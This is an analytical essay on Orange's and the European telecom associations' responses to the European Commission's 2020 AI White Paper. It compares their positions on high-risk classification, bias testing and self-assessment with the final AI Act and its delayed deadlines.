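# Orange's Response to the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence

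## The 2020 White Paper and the record of Orange's contribution

On 19 February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on artificial intelligence that set out options for a future law and invited comments from companies, researchers, campaigners and private citizens. The French telecom group Orange responded. The consultation led to the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. A company's 2020 response is therefore an early sign of what it wanted from a law it must now follow.

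Orange runs fixed and mobile networks in Europe, Africa and the Middle East. At the end of 2025 it had 340 million customers in 26 countries and revenues of 40.4 billion euros. In May 2020, Orange (2020) told the Commission that its business branch operated 70 data centres and that the group planned to spend more than 1.5 billion euros on training staff. Under its Engage2025 strategic plan, Orange wanted to use AI to make its networks smarter, run its operations more efficiently and improve customer experience. It also helped corporate customers use AI, and turned technical data from its mobile networks into anonymised statistics on where people are and how they travel, for customers such as tourism agencies, municipalities and transport companies.

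### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* started from a concern about enforcement. European law on discrimination, data protection and product safety already applied to products containing AI, but the paper argued that opaque systems make breaches hard to detect and prove. It also raised the concern that member states would take separate approaches. A German advisory commission had called for five levels of regulation, Denmark had launched a prototype "data ethics seal", and Malta had a voluntary certification system.

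The White Paper proposed a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the harm that a use of AI could do. The proposal centred on high-risk AI, and an application would normally have to meet both of two conditions to fall into that category. First, it had to be used in a sector where significant risks are to be expected. The future law would list those sectors exhaustively, and the Commission gave as examples healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control, the courts and social security. Second, the particular use had to be risky. For example, the Commission said that a fault in a hospital's appointment-scheduling system would not normally justify legislation, even though healthcare might well be a listed sector. Regulators could judge a use by whether it might have legal or similarly significant effects on people, cause injury, death or serious damage,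 or have consequences that those affected could not reasonably avoid.

As exceptions, AI for recruitment or in situations that affect workers' rights would count as high-risk whatever the sector. So would intrusive surveillance, including remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance in public places by their faces or other bodily traits. The Commission left room for further cases, such as uses that affect consumer rights. Its examples of high-risk sectors did not include telecommunications, though it wanted to review the list periodically. On a plain reading, software that sorts job applications at Orange would have counted as high-risk, but software that predicts faults in its network probably would not have.

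High-risk AI would have to meet requirements of several kinds:

- Developers would train systems on data broad enough to cover dangerous situations and representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination.
- They would keep records of the data and of their programming and training methods and, in certain justified cases, the data sets themselves.
- Those who deploy a system would get clear information on its purpose, its limits and its expected accuracy.
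- Systems would have to be robust, accurate and resistant to attack.
- People would oversee them, to a degree that depended on the use. Only a human might reject a claim for social security benefits, for example, whereas an AI system might refuse a credit card application so long as a human could review the refusal afterwards.
- Remote biometric identification would face specific requirements of its own.

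Each duty would fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk. That might be the developer during development and the deployer, the party using the system, once it was in operation.

The Commission wanted to enforce these requirements through a conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold or used. The assessment could involve testing, inspection or certification, and could cover the algorithms and the training data. Where Europe already had such procedures for a product, the AI check would become part of them. Member states could entrust the work to notified bodies, which are independent organisations they authorise to carry out assessments. A system that kept learning after its release might need repeated checks, and one that failed a check might need retraining in the EU. Foreign suppliers would face the same rules. The Commission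 conceded that some requirements, such as the duty to provide information, are not suited to a check in advance.

The White Paper suggested a voluntary label for AI that was not high-risk. A company could receive a quality mark by meeting the high-risk requirements or a similar set written for the scheme. Once a company joined, the requirements would be binding.

The Commission published a separate report alongside the White Paper on liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. Under the Product Liability Directive, manufacturers pay for damage caused by their defective products. But someone hurt by a self-driving car may struggle to prove that the car had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. The Commission considered amending the directive and asked for views on whether national courts should ease the burden of proof for people harmed by AI. It was also unsure how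 far existing safety law covered software sold on its own.

Little of this was settled policy. The Commission was fairly firm that a prior check "would be necessary" for high-risk AI, but it described most of the rest as things a law "could" contain, and concluded only that new legislation on AI "may be needed". Respondents were commenting on an outline, and some of the apparent opposition in their replies is a request for detail.

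### The consultation

The European Commission extended the consultation deadline from 19 May to 14 June 2020 and published results on 17 July. According to its results page for the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the online survey covered support for the development and uptake of AI, options for regulation, and safety and liability.

Counts of the replies differ slightly. The Commission's summary report gave more than 1,250, according to Wahl's *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper* (2020). Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith started with 1,216 in *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), but excluded 460 because they could not tell what kind of respondent had sent them. Among the rest, they found general acceptance that Europe needed a common framework. Businesses worried less than other respondents about the downsides of AI and leaned more towards lax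 rules, and the gap was wider in countries with strong commercial AI sectors.

On that basis, a large French company would probably support a European law but prefer a light one. This expectation is based on averages, however, and the questions that matter for Orange are more specific.

### What Orange itself put on record

The only evidence found that Orange contributed comes from the company itself. In Orange's *Data and AI Ethics Council*, an interview published around the time of the February 2025 Paris AI summit, Roxane Adle-Aiguier listed "our contribution to the White Paper on AI" among the things that had helped the group anticipate the AI Act. She manages the council, which advises the company on AI ethics. She did not describe the contribution further, and searches have not found its text, so its date, form and general position remain unknown. It is most likely to be in the complete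 set of replies that the European Commission offers for download, although respondents could ask for confidentiality.

Her phrase is also imprecise, because a contribution could be a position paper, answers to the online survey, or possibly input that reached the Commission through an association. The most natural reading is a reply to the consultation, since she mentioned Orange's work on the Commission's expert group separately.

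An Orange paper on a related subject does survive from those months. The Commission had published a European strategy for data on the same day as the White Paper, and Orange answered the consultation on it on 25 May 2020 with a position paper in its "Committed to Europe" series. Orange supported the strategy and urged the Commission to keep to the "light touch regulatory approach envisaged so far". It argued that firms should share data with one another under voluntary contracts, and that the law should compel access only where a market had failed in a way that competition law could not fix. It also argued that public authorities should generally pay fair compensation when they wanted companies' data. Orange asked for a strict definition of the "public interest" that can justify processing data, built around emergencies such as epidemics and natural disasters, and argued that city transport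 planning should stay on the free market.

Orange wanted light rules on its own data but welcomed an active state in cloud computing, where it faced stronger foreign competitors. It wrote that the Covid-19 crisis had exposed Europe's dependence on "non-European cloud giants". It supported public initiatives to link European cloud services and took part in the working groups of one of them, Gaia-X. It also wanted the Commission to encourage local alternatives to the big foreign providers for computing at the edge of telecom networks.

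The paper mentions AI only in passing, as something 5G will feed with data, as a subject for staff training, and as a service that Gaia-X might spread. It has nothing on high-risk uses, conformity assessment or liability. It comes closest to the White Paper's concerns in a remark on "data altruism", the donation of personal data for good causes. Orange warned that only altruists would be represented, which would leave the data sets "intrinsically biased". The company therefore understood the problem behind the Commission's proposed rules on training data, but this does not establish whether it wanted a legal duty to solve that problem.

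Orange's phrase about a light touch endorsed an approach that the Commission had already chosen for data. The Commission was proposing stricter rules for high-risk AI, and a company can consistently want free contracts for data and compulsory checks for medical software. The phrase is therefore fair evidence of Orange's general attitude in May 2020, but a poor guide to how it would answer any question in the White Paper.

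On 28 April 2020, while the consultation was open, Orange and Arborus also presented an international charter for inclusive AI, meant for companies committed to equal opportunities (Orange, 2020). The charter shows that Orange was willing to make public promises about AI, but a company might make such voluntary promises whether it welcomes a law or hopes to avoid one.

### The seat on the High-Level Expert Group

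Orange had more direct access to the Commission's thinking through Mari-Noëlle Jégo-Laveissière, then its deputy chief executive in charge of technology and innovation. She sat on the High-Level Expert Group, the 52 experts the Commission appointed to advise it on AI. The European Commission (2018) issued its call for applications on 9 March 2018 and scheduled the first meeting for 27 June. Telecompaper's *EC launches AI Alliance, names 52-strong AI expert group* (2018) reported the appointments on 14 June, with Orange among the companies represented. The date of 2016 that Adle-Aiguier gave for Jégo-Laveissière's membership in the 2025 interview therefore cannot be right.

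Orange can fairly claim a part in the groundwork for the White Paper because it had a seat on the group. The group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and non-discrimination. The Commission took the guidelines into account when it drew up the White Paper's duties for high-risk AI.

Orange's contribution was a small part of a collective text. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) counts 23 members from industry, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Every sentence in the guidelines therefore had to be acceptable to people with very different interests. The guidelines were also not binding, and an executive can accept human oversight as a principle but still object to a law that requires it or an outside body that checks it.

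### ETNO's paper as evidence

The fullest statement from the telecom industry is ETNO's position paper *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (June 2020). ETNO, now called Connect Europe, is the association of Europe's large telecom operators. It dates from 1992 and had 40 members and observers in 2023, according to the *Summary of the Joint Telecom Industry Response to the EU consultation* (2023), which it issued with GSMA, the worldwide association of mobile operators.

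ETNO welcomed the White Paper but thought it focused too much on regulation and too little on investment. It backed the cumulative test while asking for sharper definitions, accepted prior checks only for high-risk AI, and preferred liability rules that did not single out AI. It complained mainly that the Commission offered few bold measures to help Europe catch up with the United States and Asia. As part of this complaint, ETNO mistakenly wrote that the White Paper did not mention public procurement, which the Commission had proposed to support through an "Adopt AI programme".

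Orange was probably a member of ETNO in June 2020, but this is an inference. ETNO described itself as the principal policy group for European network operators, and Orange is one of the largest of them. However, ETNO did not name Orange in its argument, and *Transparency at every step*, Orange's web page about its lobbying, mentions associations in which the company takes part but does not list them.

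Orange's data paper and ETNO's AI paper, written within weeks of each other, begin with nearly the same argument. In both, fast networks bring about the "digitisation of services and industrial processes", this multiplies "IoT connections and devices" (machines and everyday objects that are online), and the resulting data help analytics and AI to grow in Europe. Either one text was adapted from the other or both drew on common industry language. The similar wording also makes some contact between the drafters more likely. But the shared passage is the least contentious in either paper, since no operator would object to praise of 5G, and it doesn't show who agreed with whom on liability.

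Even firm proof that Orange was a member of ETNO would be limited evidence of the company's own views. Members of an association bargain over a text, and some accept lines they would not have written because the subject matters little to them. ETNO's paper is good evidence of what large operators could agree on in public. It is stronger evidence of Orange's general attitudes, where the company's own data paper is similar (legal certainty is a repeated request in both), than of its position on points where operators' businesses differ, such as how much AI they sell to hospitals or public authorities. Two other operators, Telenor and Liberty Global, sent the Commission their own papers in 2020. A company may do that because it disagrees with its peers, or only because it wants officials to see its name.

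## Which uses of AI should count as high-risk

Most of the duties in the White Paper would apply only to high-risk AI, so the cost of the future law to a company like Orange depended largely on how broad that category was. In June 2020, ETNO accepted the Commission's basic design but wanted a narrower and clearer definition of high-risk AI.

### ETNO's case in 2020

ETNO first objected to the Commission's description of AI as "a collection of technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power". It said this could cover any software, and that it was unclear whether the Commission meant AI, machine learning or automated decision-making. It wanted the law to draw on the definition in the High-Level Expert Group's ethics guidelines, which describes systems that take in data about their surroundings, interpret it and choose actions towards a goal.

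The point matters to operators because their networks contain a great deal of software that adjusts settings by fixed rules or ordinary statistics. Under a loose definition, an operator would have to check all of it to find out which programs the law covered. The objection was a little harsh on the White Paper, though, because the European Commission had introduced its description with the words "simply put" and accepted that a legal definition would need to be precise enough to give legal certainty.

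ETNO called the cumulative test "very sensible". Under this test, both the sector and the particular use must be risky. ETNO thought a list of sectors would make companies' position clear. It was less happy with the condition on use, and asked the Commission to specify what counted as a "significant" impact and which "exceptional instances" would be high-risk whatever the sector.

ETNO also worried that the Commission's plan to review the list of sectors periodically would discourage investment, because a company could invest in a system and then find that the Commission had added its sector. However, ETNO asked only that the review periods be "appropriate" and did not propose an interval.

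ETNO considered biometric identification in public spaces "highly problematic" and argued that if the EU permitted it at all, it should always treat it as high-risk, in every sector.

ETNO's most consequential request was that a system count as high-risk only if the system itself directly posed the risk of damage, death or harm. To show why, ETNO asked what would happen to an operator that sells a hospital "smart connectivity", a connection whose quality AI helps to guarantee.

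### The hospital's connection under three tests

Suppose that the operator's software predicts congestion on the hospital's connection and reserves capacity for certain devices.

Under the White Paper, a regulator would first have to decide which sector the software is used in. The Commission's examples of risky sectors included healthcare but not telecommunications. The sector might be telecommunications, because the operator runs the software in its own network, and in that case the software would not be high-risk. But it might also be healthcare, because the hospital depends on the results. The regulator would then look at the particular use. A connection that carries appointment bookings would probably not be high-risk, since the Commission had said much the same about scheduling software. A connection that carries alarms from heart monitors might well be, because a failure could kill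 someone. The same product could therefore be high-risk in one part of the hospital and not in another, and the operator might not know which devices the hospital had connected.

The answer is simpler under ETNO's proposal. The software is not high-risk, whoever buys it, because the danger is indirect. If it fails, data arrive late, and a patient comes to harm only if a device or a nurse was relying on those data and the hospital had no backup. ETNO warned that if the law also counted indirect risks, uncertainty for providers and the complexity of prior checks would "increase exponentially". The concern is fair because almost anything a hospital buys, including its electricity, can contribute to a death there.

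The proposal's weakness is the word "directly". Software that looks for tumours in scans usually harms a patient only through a doctor who trusts it, yet few people would exclude it from the high-risk category for that reason. ETNO did not explain how to distinguish the doctor's reliance on this software from the nurse's reliance on an alarm. A natural way is to look at what the maker designed the software to do, and the EU eventually chose something close to this.

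The AI Act drops the sector condition. Article 6, which AI-Regulation.com reproduces in French in *Texte Définitif du Règlement IA en Français avec Table des Matières Interactive* (2024), sets out two ways AI can count as high-risk. One covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, if an outside body must check the product. Many medical devices fall under this rule. A general connectivity service normally would not, even if a medical device sends data over it.

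The other route is a list of uses in Annex III. Point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. For critical digital infrastructure, the Act's introductory recitals refer to another EU law's list, which includes providers of public telecom networks. An operator's public network can therefore fall under point 2 whether or not any hospital uses it.

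The remaining question is whether the congestion software is a "safety component". According to the recitals, safety components directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but the system can function without them. The recitals give water pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as examples. The network needs traffic management software to function, so on this reading the software is probably not high-risk. But the Act's formal definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. A regulator could try to apply that definition to congestion software on a line that carries heart monitor alarms. The recitals make this harder, but they only guide the interpretation of the law and cannot override it.

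Whether the software counts as high-risk therefore most likely depends on the hospital under the White Paper. The answer is most likely no under ETNO's proposal and probably not under the AI Act. The answers differ because the White Paper considered the customer's activity, ETNO considered the chain of events leading to harm, and the AI Act relies mainly on the software's intended function. In this example, the AI Act gives ETNO's members most of what they wanted. Its recitals also use the word "directly", although there is no evidence that ETNO was responsible for it.

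### The case against a sector test

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, took the opposing view in Opinion 4/2020, *Avis du CEPD sur le Livre blanc de la Commission européenne* (29 June 2020). It wanted a more robust and nuanced classification of risk, with appropriate safeguards for any significant potential harm. It also wanted the law to protect communities and society as well as individuals.

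The main problem with a sector test is that nobody has to examine how an AI system affects people if its sector is not on the list, unless an exception applies. For example, a telecommunications operator may use AI to score the creditworthiness of people who want a phone contract, and refuse those who score badly. Someone without a phone contract may struggle to find work or use public services. The scoring software would probably have escaped the cumulative test because of its sector, but the AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk in any sector, and its recitals mention access to telecommunication services as a reason.

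A second problem is that the White Paper draws a sharp line between high-risk AI and everything else, so a system just below the line would face no new compulsory requirements. Existing law would still apply, but the Commission doubted how well authorities could enforce it against opaque systems. A classification with more levels could impose lighter duties on moderate-risk systems.

The EDPS was also concerned about harms to society that are hard to see in individual cases. If cameras can identify everyone at a demonstration, some people will stay at home, though none of them could easily prove they were harmed. The EDPS supported a temporary ban on the automated recognition of human features in public spaces, including faces, voices and ways of walking. ETNO was worried about the same technology, but would have accepted classifying it as high-risk, with additional rules.

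The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already offered an alternative to sector lists. It requires an organisation in any sector to assess the impact of processing personal data when that processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. In July 2020, the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, also called for the White Paper's definition of high-risk applications to be revised, as Agence Europe reported in *EESC recommends that definition of risk related to artificial intelligence be reviewed*.

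The operators' best reply is that a general duty to judge risk shifts the uncertainty onto companies. A firm must decide whether to build a system long before a regulator or court rules on its assessment. Large penalties make this worse, because a cautious firm may abandon a harmless project if it can't be sure how the project will be classified. ETNO was right that companies need to know in advance which duties apply.

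However, the sector list would not have given them that certainty. ETNO praised the list for its clarity but could not tell whether its own members' hospital product belonged to a listed sector. Many AI products are sold across sectors, so the same doubt would have come up often. A list of specific uses can give companies comparable or better notice without excluding serious harm that occurs in an unlisted sector. The EDPS has the stronger argument on the choice between sectors and uses. The operators are more convincing when they object to leaving the whole classification to open-ended judgements about risk.

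### Did the associations change their minds?

The Commission proposed a list of high-risk uses in April 2021. The *ETNO-GSMA position paper on European Commission proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* welcomed the list as "more targeted" than the White Paper, which it said had "intended to identify certain sectors as high-risk". The position paper also said the new approach created more legal certainty.

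In 2020 ETNO said that the sector condition provided certainty, but a year later it joined GSMA in preferring a proposal without one. Their joint paper also describes the White Paper unfairly by leaving out its condition on use, which ETNO had supported.

In both years the associations wanted a small high-risk category with a clear boundary, and the 2021 list seemed a better way to get it. They also tried to bring back something like the old condition on use. ETNO and GSMA criticised the Commission's list as "static" and argued that a recruitment chatbot that only gives information to applicants should not be treated like one used to decide whom to hire. They wanted the classification of a system within a listed area to depend on its context, intended purpose and risk of harm.

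Orange suggested three factors for deciding whether a use of AI is high-risk. The first was the decision the system makes. Choosing which customer service agent should take a call, for example, poses no risk to safety or fundamental rights. The second was transparency, since an opaque system is harder to monitor. The third was the method, because self-learning systems could pose a greater risk than "predictive statistics". This third factor fits badly with the rest of Orange's response, which begins by praising the Commission for regulating the use of AI and not the technology. A simple statistical model that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants, for example, does more harm than a self-learning system that sorts photographs.

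The two requests are also in some tension, because the more the classification depends on context, the less a company can learn from reading the list. The associations could reply that they wanted certainty about when duties apply and flexibility to escape them when a system is harmless. This suits companies well, but regulators bear more of the risk of mistakes.

The final law gives Orange part of what it wanted. A system in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, behaviour or reliability.

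ETNO and GSMA also remained concerned that the Commission could amend the list of high-risk uses, as it could have revised the list of sectors. They asked it to announce changes in a public plan, consult widely and hold regular exchanges with industry. They still thought the definition of AI was too broad, because an annex of AI techniques included statistical approaches and Bayesian estimation, a standard way of updating estimates as new data arrive. They wanted such methods to count as AI only when used "to extract decisions from data in an automated way".

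The EU later removed the annex of techniques. The AI Act instead defines AI by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This resolves the objection to a list that the Commission could keep extending. The definition is still broader than the associations' wording, since a system that only makes predictions can count as AI, and much of the AI in telecom networks only makes predictions.

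### How networks joined the list

The 2021 paper does not discuss critical infrastructure, probably because the Commission's original list covered safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not digital infrastructure. The EU's member governments added critical digital infrastructure in the position they adopted in the Council in December 2022. The European Parliament did the same in June 2023, and the addition stayed in the final Act. The associations had welcomed a list that left out their own networks, so their approval in 2021 can't be read as approval of the final version.

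The addition may matter less than it first appears. Bruno Zerbib, the head of Orange's innovation group, described the company's uses of AI in *AI: A true game changer for connectivity networks*, an article for The European Files from around the start of 2025. The uses, some in operation and others being tested, included choosing sites for antennas, predicting faults, summarising trouble tickets for technicians and monitoring the energy use of routers, which had cut consumption on international links by 12%. None of these looks like a safety component as the recitals describe it. Zerbib also mentioned an AI tool against attacks that flood a network with traffic, but the recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity.

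Zerbib wrote that AI can help protect submarine cables by listening for activity around them, a use that is harder to classify. Such a system is close to the recitals' description of a safety component, because it is meant to protect the physical integrity of infrastructure and the cable can work without it. Orange might answer that the tool only alerts staff, who then decide what to do, but the recitals' examples include fire alarm controls, and a fire alarm also only alerts people. An operator with such a tool would have good reason to ask a regulator before assuming that it is exempt.

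Operators have more time to settle such questions than the AI Act first allowed. The Act originally applied the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. In its Digital Omnibus on AI of November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them, largely because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed in May 2026 on fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws cover.

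### What Orange has said about the reach of the rules

Orange's own public statements have been milder than those of the associations and have focused on how countries apply the rules. In its manifesto for the new European mandate, Orange (2024) supported the Commission's efforts, including the AI Act, to create a clear framework for the data economy. It asked for fully harmonised implementation that would also help European innovation. The eleven numbered proposals that close the chapters on digital markets and on security do not mention the AI Act, and cover matters such as mergers, radio spectrum and the repeal of special privacy rules for telecom companies.

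Zerbib similarly wanted member states to apply rules on data and AI in the same way, so that companies like Orange would not face "further difficulty" in launching services across Europe. In the interview that mentions the White Paper, from about the same time, Adle-Aiguier said that existing staff, tools and risk management systems gave Orange "a head start" on compliance, although it still had to work out the effects on each business line.

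Orange also has a commercial interest in the law. *Empowering ethical AI*, an undated article from its business branch, Orange Business, warns customers that the AI Act "comes with teeth" and offers to help them keep up with regulatory changes. It singles out healthcare and legal decision-making as high-risk applications that need careful monitoring. Orange Business also says it belongs to the EU AI Pact, in which companies make voluntary commitments to prepare for the Act. A firm that sells help with regulation has less reason than most to call the rules unworkable, so Orange's public acceptance of them is only moderate evidence of what it would prefer.

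In *Telecom Operators* (2025), the chief executives of Orange and Deutsche Telekom called for a "fundamental overhaul" of telecom regulation. They wanted Europe to develop its own AI instead of only using foreign tools. It was published the day before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not mention the AI Act or ask for a delay.

Christel Heydemann, Orange's chief executive, was more critical on 16 April 2026, when she testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Christel Heydemann* (2026), she described the accumulation of reporting and compliance duties as one of the most pernicious forms of structural dependence. She named laws on sustainability, cybersecurity, financial services and pay transparency, but not the AI Act. She also said the simplifications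 promised in the "Omnibus package" had not yet substantially reduced the burden. She was discussing company reporting, which the EU was simplifying through separate legislation, so her criticism does not necessarily extend to the Digital Omnibus on AI.

Her remarks on AI were about differences between countries. She said that fragmented rules could prevent European industrial champions from adopting AI, and that Orange, which operates in eight European countries, could not immediately extend a successful service from one of them to the whole EU. She gave the example of data protection, saying that the French regulator interprets the GDPR more strictly than its counterparts elsewhere. Orange's *EC consultation on the EU Data Strategy* (2020) had already asked for harmonised guidelines on the GDPR, especially on how to anonymise data.

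A narrower list of high-risk uses would do little to address this complaint. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but national authorities enforce much of it, and ETNO and GSMA doubted in 2021 that these authorities would all assess risk the same way. If the French authority decided that a cable monitoring system was a safety component and the Spanish one disagreed, Orange would face the kind of fragmentation Heydemann described, even under the same law.

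## Who should check high-risk AI before it is sold

Someone has to check that a high-risk system meets the requirements. The White Paper would have let member states entrust these checks to notified bodies, but it did not settle when a company could check its own system.

ETNO accepted a check before sale for high-risk AI. It wrote that such checks would help confirm that AI reflects European values and rules, and called them a "reasonable complement" to liability after harm. As the Commission had already proposed, ETNO wanted the law to exempt all other AI and to require systems from outside the EU to pass the same check before being used in Europe.

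ETNO worried mainly that AI developed in Europe would reach the market much more slowly if regulators or assessment bodies intervened "during the development process". It did not estimate the delay. It also did not say whether it would accept an outside body that tested only the finished product, and it never asked outright for companies to assess themselves. The line between development and finished product is hard to draw for software because many developers release a new version every few weeks.

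### Proving that data are unbiased

ETNO objected in more detail to what the assessors would check. The White Paper would require representative training data, and ETNO responded that proving the absence of bias could be "challenging and impractical". A company can only find out whether its system treats ethnic groups differently if it knows who belongs to which group. But the GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, and sensitive data can leak, so many companies choose not to keep it.

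Suppose an operator uses software to shortlist applicants for technicians' jobs. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 belong to an ethnic minority. The software shortlists 30 of those 200 (15%) and 240 of the other 800 (30%). Anyone with a record of the applicants' ethnicity would notice the gap and could look for its cause. But the operator never asked about ethnicity, so it knows only that the software shortlisted 270 of the 1,000. The software may still discriminate without data on ethnicity, for example by marking down certain postcodes.

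ETNO was right that the two duties conflict, but that is as much a reason to adjust the privacy rules or test in another way as to drop the check. For example, the operator could ask a sample of applicants to volunteer their ethnicity, or submit pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) argued that developers can use broad data sets and still respect the GDPR. In *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, they suggested that the relevant characteristics should be represented across the training data sets as a whole, but not necessarily in each one. They did not explain how a company could test for bias on a characteristic it does not record.

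The EU later addressed the conflict in Article 10 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, which lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This answers most of ETNO's objection, although a company that never collected the data still has to obtain it.

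ETNO also wanted the law to define strictly when companies must keep their training data, and objected to storing it indefinitely because the volumes could be enormous. Orange, in its own paper of May 2020, complained instead that the obligation to erase data after a year made it impossible to compare one year with another, and asked for more freedom to keep data for research. The GDPR itself sets no fixed period. The two positions are compatible, since a company may want to be allowed to keep data without being required to.

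### What inspectors could see

ETNO accepted that authorities could demand to see an AI system's results and decisions. It considered access to algorithms and data models disproportionate because inspections could expose business secrets, except where the system posed a risk to public health or national security.

In the invented example, an authority that knew the applicants' ethnicity could find the gap from the results alone. But it might need access to the model to find out why the gap exists, or how the software would treat applicants unlike any it has processed so far. ETNO's exception would not apply, because discrimination in hiring threatens neither public health nor national security.

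Belfield and colleagues agreed that testing a system against clear benchmarks may be enough in many cases. They thought some cases would also require the training data, the code or full details of the model, and wanted testing centres to follow strict confidentiality and cybersecurity rules. The disagreement was therefore mainly about the exceptions. The AI Act is closer to the researchers' position. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can obtain the source code of a high-risk system if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. They can do this when the concern is discrimination as well as when it is a threat to health or security.

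### The case for independent assessors

The strongest opposition to self-assessment came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at the University of Oxford. In its *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the group supported independent assessment before high-risk AI enters the market. It wrote that self-assessment would not be "sufficient or fair", because some high-risk systems could cause catastrophes and small companies would struggle with the work. In a footnote, it allowed that self-assessment might suit some systems if the law had more levels of risk.

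Belfield and colleagues urged the Commission to keep independent testing centres and not to weaken the proposal. They argued that self-assessment would burden small companies and that developers are often not experts in the harm their systems could do. They named Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon as examples of failed self-assessment, without going into detail.

Outside checks also cost small companies money, so the argument about burden depends on who pays for the testing centres. Boeing is a good example, because American regulators had delegated much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff before two of the aircraft crashed. Volkswagen is a weaker example, because it deceived outside examiners by programming its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and cheat on them.

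Both groups wanted further checks after release. The Centre for the Governance of AI thought these were particularly important for systems that keep learning, and Belfield and colleagues also wanted them for software updates. Belfield and colleagues opposed any exemption for systems already in use. They also wanted testing centres to advise companies before, during and after the assessment, and to be involved in any confidential trial of a high-risk system. ETNO feared this kind of involvement during development, but the researchers thought it would help small companies in particular.

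Independent assessors need reliable tests, which is a practical difficulty for the researchers' proposal. The Centre for the Governance of AI acknowledged this, quoting a 2019 report by the research organisation RAND that testing methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications are safe, and asked the Commission to fund research on testing. Weak methods are also a problem for self-assessment, and a company that wants to sell its product has more reason than an independent assessor to interpret an unclear result generously.

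Neither side had the evidence to settle the matter. Regulators could get it by randomly sampling similar systems, some approved by the companies themselves and some by outside bodies, and having new assessors check them without knowing which were which. If the assessors found serious failures about equally often in both groups, self-assessment would probably be enough for that kind of system. If they found many more among the self-assessed systems, the case for outside checks would be strong. The samples would have to be random rather than based on complaints, because rejected job applicants, for example, rarely know that software treated them unfairly. Regulators would also have to measure how many weeks an outside check adds, since ETNO's objection depends on this delay.

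### What Article 43 requires

The Commission soon moved towards self-assessment. Its impact assessment for the 2021 proposal described an option with outside checks for AI in products and internal checks for other high-risk systems. The final AI Act broadly follows this division.

The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the rules as adopted in 2024, which the Digital Omnibus on AI has since amended. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas. In seven of them, including employment and critical infrastructure, the provider checks the system itself through "internal control", without a notified body. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act and examines its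 technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements.

In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where these exist. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, and a system that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A provider that does not meet this condition for internal control needs a notified body, which examines the quality management system and the technical documentation under the European Commission's *Annex VII*. The provider can usually choose its notified body, so these bodies may have some incentive to be lenient. For AI in products such as medical devices, the AI check becomes part of the product's existing assessment.

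Any high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This gives the researchers part of what they wanted on reassessment. But the Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly. Belfield and colleagues opposed this kind of exemption.

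Article 43 suited the operators, though this does not prove that ETNO influenced it. Prior checks are limited to high-risk AI and apply to foreign providers too, as ETNO asked. For most listed uses, no outside body takes part at any stage, which goes further than ETNO's objection to intervention during development. If Orange developed its own recruitment software, or a safety component for its network, it could normally assess the system itself.

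Article 43 lets the Commission change this arrangement by extending outside assessment to the other seven areas, taking into account how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A comparison of self-assessed and independently assessed systems would therefore help the Commission decide whether to do so, but it cannot start properly until the duties for Annex III uses apply.

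### The missing standards

Self-assessment is weakest as a safeguard when standards are missing. A biometrics provider must then go to a notified body, but a provider of recruitment software can still assess itself, and it has to decide on its own what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

The standards were late, and the European Commission acknowledged in its proposal for the Digital Omnibus that designating the bodies that would carry out assessments was also delayed. Delays therefore affected both routes. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 had made the later deadline for Annex III uses law but left the duties unchanged. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

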